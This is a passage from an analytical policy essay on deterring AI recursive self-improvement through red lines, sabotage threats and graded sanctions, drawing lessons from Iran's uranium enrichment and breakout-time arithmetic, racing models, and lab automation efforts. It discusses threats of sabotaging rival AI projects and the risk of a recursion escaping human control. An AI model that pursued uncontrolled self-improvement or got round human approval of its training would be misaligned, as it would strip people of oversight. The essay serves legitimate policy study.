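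The last remedy is to respond to each step in proportion. Maass recommends diverse and cheaper kinds of retaliation, such as economic sanctions, because few would believe a threat of war over a small loss. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to show "rising discomfort" through increasingly strong measures. Suppose that in the worked example the rival loses 0.5 units by imposing a new trade restriction, which has a one-in-four chance of getting the latest step reversed. By Maass's rule, the restriction is worth imposing once the rival loses more than 2 units from a step, which happens in quarter 7 instead of quarter 31.

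Mild penalties are more believable, but the builder may accept them and carry on. Maass argues that Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and went ahead because he valued the peninsula more than avoiding them. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at over $100 billion. A government that thought AI would decide the contest between the great powers would also accept heavy trade disruption. The penalties would therefore have to grow as people's role in AI research shrank, and the builder would have to know this in advance.

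A combination looks more promising than any one of these. States could use graded penalties for the gradual loss of human control, including cursory approval, and reserve the threat of sabotage for training runs that nobody has approved. They would still disagree about how careful a review has to be, but misjudging this would lead to a trade restriction rather than an attack.

### Deliberate ambiguity

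Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs such a precise line. They see precise red lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing talks as three ways to shape a rival's view of the risks, and they want states to use all three. They cite the American warnings about cyberattacks and the legal standard of "reasonable" conduct. They also cite tax law, which mostly avoids such loose standards and which they consider particularly fragile.

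As with tax law, a precise rule shows people how to get around it. A lab could comply by keeping one nominal human approver. A ban on research without "meaningful" human control would be harder to evade, but there would be no court to settle what "meaningful" meant. Each dispute between rival states would therefore end in either a penalty or a decision to let the matter pass. If a state let enough small steps pass, its rival could reasonably conclude that the ban allowed them.

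The cyberattack example is less useful for understanding gradual change. A nationwide blackout would be a sudden disaster, so a government would know that an attacker had gone too far even if it had never said exactly where the limit was. Removing a little more human work each quarter would cause no such sudden event. The warning also has not stopped smaller attacks. Maass lists cyberattacks among the signs of growing antagonism between the United States and both China and Russia.

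Schelling makes a stronger case for ambiguity. A country that sometimes reacts when it doesn't have to can make small trespasses less tempting, much as "an occasional booby trap placed at random" would. If a rival had a 5 per cent chance of attacking in any quarter, the lab in the worked example would have a 68 per cent chance of being hit during the five and a half years it needs to reach a tenfold speedup. A builder that considered the risk over the whole route might well choose another. But if two countries threatened each other in this way and neither backed down, there would be a 90 per cent chance of at least one attack over the same period, which is far too dangerous between nuclear powers.

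Vagueness about what a government forbids is much riskier here than vagueness about how it will respond. In the 1950s, the United States said it might respond to an attack on the island of Quemoy, depending on whether the attack seemed part of an assault on Taiwan. The same approach to AI would mean judging each small step by whether it seemed part of a bid for dominance, and the two sides would rarely agree. It would be safer to say plainly that no large training run may start without a person's informed approval, and to leave open whether the response would be sanctions, sabotage or something worse.

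A clear rule would also help a rival understand the early sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja would use as a warning. The rival would be more likely to see why it was attacked if the sabotage followed an unapproved training run than if its lab had made dozens of small changes that quarter and it had to guess which one was the cause.

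## What enrichment red lines and breakout times show

Governments have spent decades trying to stop other countries partway to a nuclear weapon. Uranium enrichment, like research automation, can proceed in small steps, most of them lawful. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves use the American effort against Iran's nuclear programme as their example of preemption. They wrote in September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and there is now more than a year of further evidence.

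### Why the early stages take most of the work

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share. A plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier molecules outwards. One centrifuge separates very little, so plants link many together. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, some research reactors use 20 per cent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent.

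Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of enriched product and a mass T of waste, known as tails. If f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, the work is

S = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material approaches either pure isotope.

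The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing that amount at 90 per cent enrichment takes about 5,360 separative work units (SWU), starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the tails.

| Enrichment | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Work done so far | Share of the work to 90% |
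|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 3,500 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 3.67% | 681 kg | 3,170 SWU | 59% |
| 5% | 500 kg | 3,600 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,220 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

The early stages of enrichment take most of the work because they remove most of the unwanted uranium-238. Going from natural uranium to 20 per cent removes nearly 3,400 kg of it, and going from 20 to 90 per cent removes only another 97 kg.

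The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets no limit on how far a country may enrich uranium for declared, peaceful purposes. A country can therefore do nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb while making fuel for a research reactor, and nearly all of it by enriching to 60 per cent, without breaking the treaty.

Breakout time measures how close such a country is. It is the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so, or roughly

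breakout time = separative work remaining / separative work the plant can do per year.

Breakout time does not include turning the enriched uranium gas into metal and building a working weapon, which could take months or more than a year.

### Stuxnet and the line of 2012

Sabotage of Iran's programme began before anyone had announced a precise red line. In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at the Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran took about 1,000 machines out of service and replaced them within months. Estimates of how long this delayed the programme range from almost no time to about two years. The attack did not start a war, but Iran began enriching to 20 per cent for the first time in February 2010, while the attack was under way. Iran could not have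 learned from the attack where to stop, because the saboteurs had neither admitted it nor tied it to a threshold.

On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line near the top. The drawing showed that Iran had completed low enrichment and was 70 per cent of the way to a bomb. It would be 90 per cent of the way there after the next stage, when it had enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent for one weapon. Both figures are close to those in the table. Netanyahu wanted the world to stop Iran before it completed that second stage.

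President Obama had set a later red line, at an Iranian nuclear weapon. Hymans and Gratias trace the disagreement to Netanyahu's unstated assumption that having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb is essentially the same as having the bomb. The choice of line mattered because Iran was already close to having enough uranium. Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, cited an estimate that it could have enough at weapons grade in as little as two to four months. Singh argued that clear lines would help diplomacy and prevent conflict, and would not automatically lead to war.

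Iran did not cross Netanyahu's line. By November 2013 it had made more than 400 kg of gas enriched to 20 per cent, well above the 240 kg or so that analysts thought enough for a bomb after further enrichment. But it had turned much of this into a solid oxide for reactor fuel and held less than 200 kg as gas. Iran had begun the conversion before the speech, so it is unclear how much the line influenced Iran.

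At best, the line stopped Iran from accumulating one material in one form. It did not cover centrifuges, and Iran installed thousands more over the following year, including its first large group of an advanced type. With more centrifuges, Iran could break out faster from the same stock. Iran could also have turned the oxide back into gas, although inspectors would probably have noticed.

### The one-year target

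The 2015 nuclear deal took a broader approach. American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year, up from two or three months. Iran agreed to use no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for enrichment, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium.

The formula gives roughly the one-year breakout time that the negotiators were aiming for. If each centrifuge did 0.9 SWU a year, the plant could do about 4,550 SWU a year. A bomb needed 5,360 SWU, and Iran would already have done about 940 of them to make its permitted stock. The remaining 4,420 would have taken just under 12 months. Inspectors visited often enough that other governments would have learned of a breakout early in that period.

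The deal held until May 2018, when Donald Trump withdrew the United States even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. The red line failed because a government left the agreement that supported it, not because Iran had found a way to cheat.

Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021. The following month it stopped admitting inspectors to the workshops where it made and tested centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In April an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and, within days, began enriching to 60 per cent. The explosion may have been meant to slow Iran down, but it also gave Iran an occasion for its largest step yet towards weapons-grade uranium.

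The same 5,060 centrifuges could enrich enough 60 per cent material for a bomb in about five days. This would take 49 kg of uranium and only 62 SWU. That is less work than one would calculate from the table, because a country with material to spare can save time by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. Rearranging the centrifuges would take longer in practice, but there was no longer a year's warning.

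American red lines had meanwhile become less precise. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes Joe Biden's promise in June 2021 that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch", and a warning from his envoy, Robert Malley, that the United States would not sit idly by if Iran's advances got "too close for comfort". By May 2022 Iran had about 43 kg of uranium at 60 per cent, slightly more than a bomb's worth by the IAEA's measure, and nobody attacked. In 2024, Noronha's *Blocking the Breakout* still urged American policymakers to identify, declare and enforce a line.

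### The strikes and what followed

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which was enough for ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. The attacks therefore enforced something like Netanyahu's old red line against the capability to build a bomb, rather than Obama's against acquiring one. They came three years after Iran had accumulated enough enriched uranium for its first bomb.

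Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching because of this damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Iran's highly enriched uranium was harder to destroy than its centrifuges. In early 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of it was still intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. This matters because most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb has already been done on that stock. A hidden plant with a capacity of 500 separative work units (SWU) a year, about a ninth of that assumed under the 2015 deal, would need almost 11 years to make enough material for a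 bomb from natural uranium, but only about 45 days from the stock enriched to 60 per cent.

The attacks also ended the inspections that had made the stock measurable. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended enrichment*. By November 2026, they had been unable to track it for almost a year and a half. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

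Attempts to restore access failed. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, agreed to new procedures in September and ended that agreement in November. In February 2026 it told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". By then the agency was relying on commercial satellite images. These showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles carried.

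On 28 February, two days after a round of indirect talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. A ceasefire took effect in April. In June the two sides prepared a memorandum. It required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran maintained that it had a right to enrich uranium and to keep the material.

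The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant that quarter. In November a senior Iranian official repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country, while members of parliament debated withdrawing from the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). By early December talks had stalled, the two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the United States was blockading Iran's ports (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

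Force clearly delayed large-scale enrichment in Iran, but it is too early to say whether it prevented an Iranian bomb. The consequences so far include a second war within nine months, the loss of inspections, and a stronger case within Iran for leaving the treaty. A government that sabotaged an AI project could face a similar problem, since its rival would probably respond by restricting whatever access outsiders had.

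### China, Iraq and North Korea

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this as a sign that states may contemplate extreme measures when a rival is about to grow stronger. The outcome supports their case less, because the United States did not attack. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China carry out a test than attack without provocation. China tested a bomb the next month, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

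In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret enrichment programme, whose full extent inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The raid may have both closed one route to a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another.

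North Korea crossed several lines without being attacked. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear complex to stop North Korea from extracting plutonium from spent fuel, then negotiated a freeze. The freeze collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced it was leaving the NPT and extracted the plutonium. In May 2003 the American and South Korean presidents said they would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. North Korea tested one in October 2006, and the United States shifted to warning it not to sell weapons or nuclear material to others.

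The main obstacle to an attack was North Korea's ability to retaliate. Its artillery could reach Seoul, so attacking one reactor complex might have caused enormous casualties in an allied capital. By 2018 most nuclear experts thought it was too late to persuade North Korea to disarm, according to the International Security Studies Forum's roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*.

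### Where to draw a nuclear line

A government can set a nuclear red line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. In their study of red lines in nonproliferation, Altman and Miller found that scholars had said almost nothing about the tradeoffs between these choices. They ask which weaknesses in each line let a country advance its programme while limiting the punishment. The cases above suggest some answers.

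| Red line | What a country can do without crossing it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Any enrichment | Train scientists and make centrifuge parts | Iran enriched despite Security Council demands from 2006, and met sanctions and sabotage before it met bombs |
| A bomb's worth of 20% gas | Add centrifuges and store the uranium as oxide | Iran did both in 2012 and 2013 |
| Limits on machines, enrichment and stock | Research better centrifuges within agreed limits | Iran complied until after the United States withdrew |
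| Building a weapon | Accumulate uranium at 60% | Iran collected enough for ten bombs |
| Testing a weapon | Build and store untested bombs | North Korea tested anyway and already had the means to deter an attack |

A red line set early in a nuclear programme leaves more time to respond, but it may forbid work that has a plausible civilian purpose. Crossing a later line is better evidence of a threat, but may leave too little time to respond. A nuclear test is the easiest violation to recognise, but it is the least useful one to wait for because the state has already built a device by then.

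An intelligence recursion is more like building a nuclear weapon than enriching uranium. It comes late, after a lab has developed most of the necessary capabilities, and it happens indoors. The nearest AI counterpart to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal would be limits on chips, automated research and training runs that together give rivals enough time to respond.

Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticises early efforts on Iran for focusing too much on where to draw the line, and argues that a preference for tangible indicators can distract governments from what the other side wants. The criticism is fair, since the meaning of Iran's uranium stock changed when the 2015 bargain collapsed. But a rival's goals are hard to observe and can change, so governments will still want something they can count.

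### How far the comparison with AI goes

Intelligence recursion has no unit of measurement comparable to a kilogram of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, so less than 2 per cent of the total was unverified. METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic was far less precise, even with the company's help.

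Even a perfect count of an AI developer's chips would not give a reliable breakout time, because nobody knows how much computing a recursion needs to reach superintelligence, and the amount falls as software improves. For uranium, physics fixes the separative work needed for a bomb's worth, so the amount was the same in 2025 as in 1964. If two states limited their chips so that a breakout would take a year, the sixteenfold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier would shorten the breakout time to about three weeks by the end of the first year. The states would have to keep tightening the limit to preserve a year's warning.

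Inspectors could help with this, but Iran had accepted inspections under the NPT long before the crisis, and it had few enrichment plants. States have no inspection system for AI laboratories. They would have to build one while their companies were competing, and agree to show a rival some of their most valuable secrets.

High enrichment also has few civilian uses. Most countries with nuclear power never need uranium enriched above 5 per cent, so they give up little by staying below 20 per cent. Automating research is much closer to the ordinary business of an AI company, so a ban would require companies to give up more.

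The comparison works best for the physical side of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that advanced chips, like uranium, are scarce inputs that governments can track. A large datacenter is also easier to find than a hall of centrifuges, which can fit inside a mountain. Enriched uranium and a model's weights both store work that a state has already done, but the weights are harder to contain. If Iran moves half its uranium to a second tunnel, each tunnel holds half, whereas a lab that copies its model to a second datacenter has a complete model in both.

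Time may be the most important difference. Iran took more than a decade to go from first enriching uranium to 20 per cent to having enough 60 per cent uranium for ten bombs, and it would still have needed months to build a weapon. Other governments had time to negotiate, impose sanctions, change their minds and negotiate again. They let about three years pass between Iran having enough enriched uranium for one bomb and the strikes, which is longer than any of the response windows calculated earlier for a recursion.

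The last step could also be much shorter for AI. A lab that already had the models would need no new plant and perhaps no new chips, so its breakout time to recursion could be close to zero. The 2015 deal provided a year's warning before Iran could have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. With a red line at recursion, most of the warning would come after a lab had crossed the line but before the recursion produced results.

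Finally, the enforcers were much stronger than the countries they attacked. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran in 2025 had nuclear weapons. Even so, Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and kept fighting for months. The United States chose not to attack China or North Korea even before either had tested a bomb. MAIM would require the United States and China to threaten each other when both can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

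For that reason, the decisions not to attack in 1964 and 1994 are better guides than the raids on Iraq and Iran to how a government would treat a rival superpower's AI project. They suggest that leaders may seriously discuss an attack, find the risks too great and accept the result. A government might still fear superintelligence much more than Johnson's advisers feared a Chinese bomb, and it could choose covert sabotage over bombing. Stuxnet, the closest precedent for that choice, avoided war, but Iran replaced the damaged machines within months and later enriched uranium to higher levels than before.

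## Whether naming the line makes it a finish line

Iran stayed below the red line that Netanyahu drew in 2012 and installed more centrifuges instead. A red line at recursion could have a worse effect, because a government that threatens to attack over that step also shows its rivals how much it thinks the step matters, and they may decide to get there first.

### Where the worry comes from

Several of the main published criticisms of MAIM contain parts of this finish-line worry, but none sets it out in full. Mazarr comes closest, arguing that a side which "can race to superintelligence before it gets hit" could then stop its rival from attacking.

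An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues more broadly that the advantage of building AGI first turns a standoff "from a stalemate into a sprint", in which each side is tempted to launch an unsafe system before the other can. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In standard investment theory, waiting is worth more when a mistake would do more damage. But coming second in the modeled race is ruinous, so waiting loses much of its value, and the players go ahead however large the shared catastrophe might be.

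Both works blame the size of the prize, and neither blames the announcement of a red line. Blaming the announcement takes a further argument, which makes four claims:

1. Naming recursion tells rivals which step is decisive.
2. It raises the value they place on being first.
3. It shows them how far they can safely go, so they build everything up to the line and then sprint.
4. A state that finishes the sprint becomes too strong to punish.

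Announcing the red line can change a rival's beliefs only if the rival did not already think recursion was decisive. But the announcement could make a sprint easier even for a rival that already did.

### When a sprint is worth the risk

Let p be a state's chance of finishing a recursion before a rival disrupts it, V the value of the prize, K the cost of the sprint, and L the further loss if the rival does disrupt it. The state sprints if

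pV > K + (1 − p)L, which gives p > (K + L) / (V + L).

This is the earlier test of whether sabotage deters a builder, with p in place of 1 − s. It separates the things that naming the line could change. The figures below are invented.

| What the announcement changes | New value | Chance of finishing needed to justify a sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | V = 100, K = 5, L = 50 | 37% |
| The builder thinks the prize is larger | V = 150 | 28% |
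| The builder expects a harsher response | L = 100 | 53% |
| The builder has to spend more on protection | K = 25 | 50% |

If an announcement had all three effects, the threshold would be 50 per cent, so naming the line would deter more than it attracted. If it only made the prize look larger, the threshold would fall to 28 per cent. A government therefore gets the worst result if it stresses how decisive recursion would be without convincing anyone that it would act.

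V also includes the value of not losing to someone else. A government gives its rivals another reason to hurry if it forbids them to pursue recursion while its own companies approach it.

### Preparing below the line

Naming the line also changes p, because the builder then knows when it is safe. Suppose a project takes 24 months and the rival has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it each month under a vague threat. The builder has a 29 per cent chance of finishing, which is too low to justify a sprint with the original figures.

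Now suppose the rival announces that it will attack only after people have left the research process. Each month after they leave, it has a 25 per cent chance of stopping the project. The builder's chance of finishing depends on how much work is left when it crosses the line.

| Time from crossing the line to finishing | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 18% |
| 3 months | 42% |
| 1 month | 75% |

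Naming the line deters a builder that needs six months but encourages one that can shorten the forbidden part to three. The shorter period raises the chance of finishing from 29 to 42 per cent, which makes a sprint worthwhile. The builder can shorten the forbidden part by buying chips, training models and testing automated research tools beforehand, all of which the line permits. To deter a one-month sprint, the rival would need a 63 per cent chance of stopping the project within that month, but detection alone might take three months.

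OpenAI's own restrictions illustrate on a small scale how work moves to whatever is still allowed. In August 2026 the company found early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, and required staff to run it in more secure research environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power that Astra-class models used in the affected kind of training fell by 59 per cent the following week. Other models' use rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. This was only one week at one company that had set the restrictions itself, but it suggests that a ban on one activity may leave nearly all of a lab's capacity available for building towards it.

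The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would help, since it makes approaching the line risky as well as crossing it. In the example with three months left, a 3 per cent monthly risk of disruption during the 21 months of preparation would cut the builder's chance of finishing from 42 to 22 per cent. But a state that had not yet crossed the line would face a 47 per cent chance of sabotage. Limits on the preparation itself, such as on the chips available for automated research, would do the same without attacks on permitted work.

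### The winner's veto

In the model, the builder suffers the loss L only if its sprint fails. This is Mazarr's point in mathematical form. If the rival could punish the builder even after it succeeded, the condition for a sprint would be

pV > K + L.

With the original figures, the builder would then need a 55 per cent chance of finishing, compared with 37 per cent if success made it immune. The difference grows with the punishment. If L were 100, no chance of success would justify a sprint against a rival that could still punish the winner, but with the veto a 53 per cent chance would be enough. A harsher threat still raises that threshold but can never rule out a sprint, because the builder may hope to finish before the punishment arrives.

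The veto would exist even if no one had named the line. The announcement adds a starting signal, since both sides know that the danger of attack begins when one of them crosses the line and ends when that side wins.

Mazarr's own expectation of gradual progress weakens the point. A leader would then spend years growing stronger while its rivals could still hurt it, so there would be no moment of immunity to race towards. The veto is a serious problem only if a recursion is fast and gives the winner nearly complete dominance. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces could survive a superintelligent opponent, the winner would still have to fear retaliation for its gravest acts.

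### When rivals know each other's strength

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to combine the threat of sabotage with inspections and other forms of openness. One of the best-known models of an AI race, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggests that some kinds of openness could make matters worse. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

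A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two such teams, with μ at 2, the formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
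| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 would accept a 90 per cent chance of disaster to stay in front, while one ahead by 1 or more could be completely safe. Openness is therefore dangerous mainly because it may reveal a close race.

The result depends on how hostile the teams are and how much a team can gain by taking risks. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the chance of disaster falls from 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 per cent when both capabilities are public.

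The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this by letting luck play a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival is

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. Suppose two equal states start level and one gives up 0.2 of its safety. If m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If m is 10, it rises to 88 per cent, a much stronger temptation. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge except when the race was highly decisive.

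Neither model covers what happens when a government names a red line, because the states in both already know what they are racing for. Those states also cannot sabotage each other or agree to stop. The models are more relevant to the inspections that might accompany the line. Publishing each side's capabilities does the most harm when a race is close and highly decisive, as it would be if a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into dominance. Inspectors could reduce the danger if they checked whether people still direct a lab's research but did not report how good its AI models are.

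A state can also race because it overestimates its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which continued partly because the Americans did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Openness about progress would have eased that race, because one side was far ahead of the other.

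### A goal before anyone forbade it

If states and companies already see recursion as a prize, naming it as a red line tells them little new. Leaders have for years described AI in general as decisive. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" a day after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down, according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). But neither leader singled out automated research.

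Hendrycks and Khoja quote the argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that because AI can help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This is almost exactly the belief that the red line is supposed to reveal. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year or a month.

In October 2025 Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He called these goals the core thrust of the company's research.

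On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as three days of research output, but the figure measures how long the agents ran, which is weak evidence of what they achieved. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work.

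The target date for the second goal is still March 2028. OpenAI wants this researcher to work under human supervision, which would keep it just short of the red line, read literally. The company says the benefits of automated research do not make rapid recursive self-improvement "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Its declared programme therefore looks much like the preparation feared in the sprint model, although OpenAI's reasons are commercial and scientific and it has not announced a plan to sprint.

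Altman announced these goals seven months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, so the timing alone can't show that OpenAI would have chosen them without MAIM. But OpenAI's stated reasons are cheaper intelligence, help with alignment and better defences against dangerous AI, none of which depends on a red line. Altman was also discussing AI-led research before he set dates for the goals. American companies are very unlikely to have learned from their critics that automating research would be valuable.

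Chinese companies are pursuing it too. In September 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) told the Hong Kong stock exchange how it would spend about HK$39.3 billion of new money. 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, or "Zhipu Gives an Early Look at GLM-6.0", reports that about 60 per cent will go to its next model, to a "fully self-training" system, and to computing power for both. The company defines self-training as a loop in which each model learns in an environment that the previous one built. The models would also generate training data, which people would still spot-check, and improve the software they run on.

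Five days after that announcement, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie said that one of its models had, in two weeks, tripled the speed of the system that serves it. Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop already exists" (凤凰网, *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环*, or "Tang Jie Posts That Zhipu Has Achieved the Smallest Loop of RSI", 2026). People still set the goals, built the feedback that guided the model and reviewed every high-risk change. In November Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

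Chinese AI companies want recursive self-improvement, but they may not see it as a route to world dominance. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls it "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that is right, an American red line could increase the appeal of recursive self-improvement most in Beijing, because officials there would learn that Washington would fight over something their engineers treat as a way to train better models.

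A remark by Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggests how a red line could become a finish line. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them. Although Xu also acknowledged the need for balance, he took the American warnings partly as evidence that China was behind. Beijing has dismissed some of the same warnings as fearmongering meant to hold China back, and it might see a red line the same way.

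### Replies to the worry

If a rival is sure to destroy the prize, p is zero in the sprint model and the state does not sprint, however large V is. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly doubt that a state would bid for dominance at all costs if it expected a robust response. This reply is sound, but the more a government talks up the prize, the closer to certain its threat of sabotage has to be. If the builder values the prize at 1,000 instead of 100, a 5 per cent chance of finishing justifies a sprint, so sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. However, sabotage seems more likely to delay a project than to end it.

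Another reply is that silence would be worse. If a government would attack over recursion but never says so, its rival may cross the line without knowing, and the first warning might be an act of sabotage. Silence would also hide little, since companies publish their target dates. Both points favour telling the rival something, but neither requires a public speech about which technology will decide the future. Officials could explain privately which activity they would respond to, without claiming that whoever masters it will rule. That would give the rival's companies less to quote when raising money, although private messages are easier to ignore or deny.

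A government could also describe the line as a shared danger, since a recursion that escaped control would threaten every country. This description could build on language China already uses. Thorbecke reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether it could exceed human control.

*Strategic Preemption* explains why the danger alone might not stop anyone. Leaving sabotage aside, let q be the chance that a recursion ends in disaster, D the loss from that disaster, and r the chance that the rival will build one if this state does not. By going ahead, the state adds an expected loss of

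(1 − r)qD.

If the state is sure its rival will go ahead anyway, r is 1 and the extra loss is zero, however large D is. If q is 20 per cent and D is 500, the extra loss is 10 when r is 90 per cent and 50 when r is 50 per cent. A warning about disaster therefore restrains a state only to the extent that it believes its rival might hold back.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that r is not fixed, because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection against supporters of a race, who treat it as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. By the same reasoning, a state that visibly stays away from recursion can lower r and make restraint more attractive to its rival, but it can't expect the same effect from only telling others to stay away.

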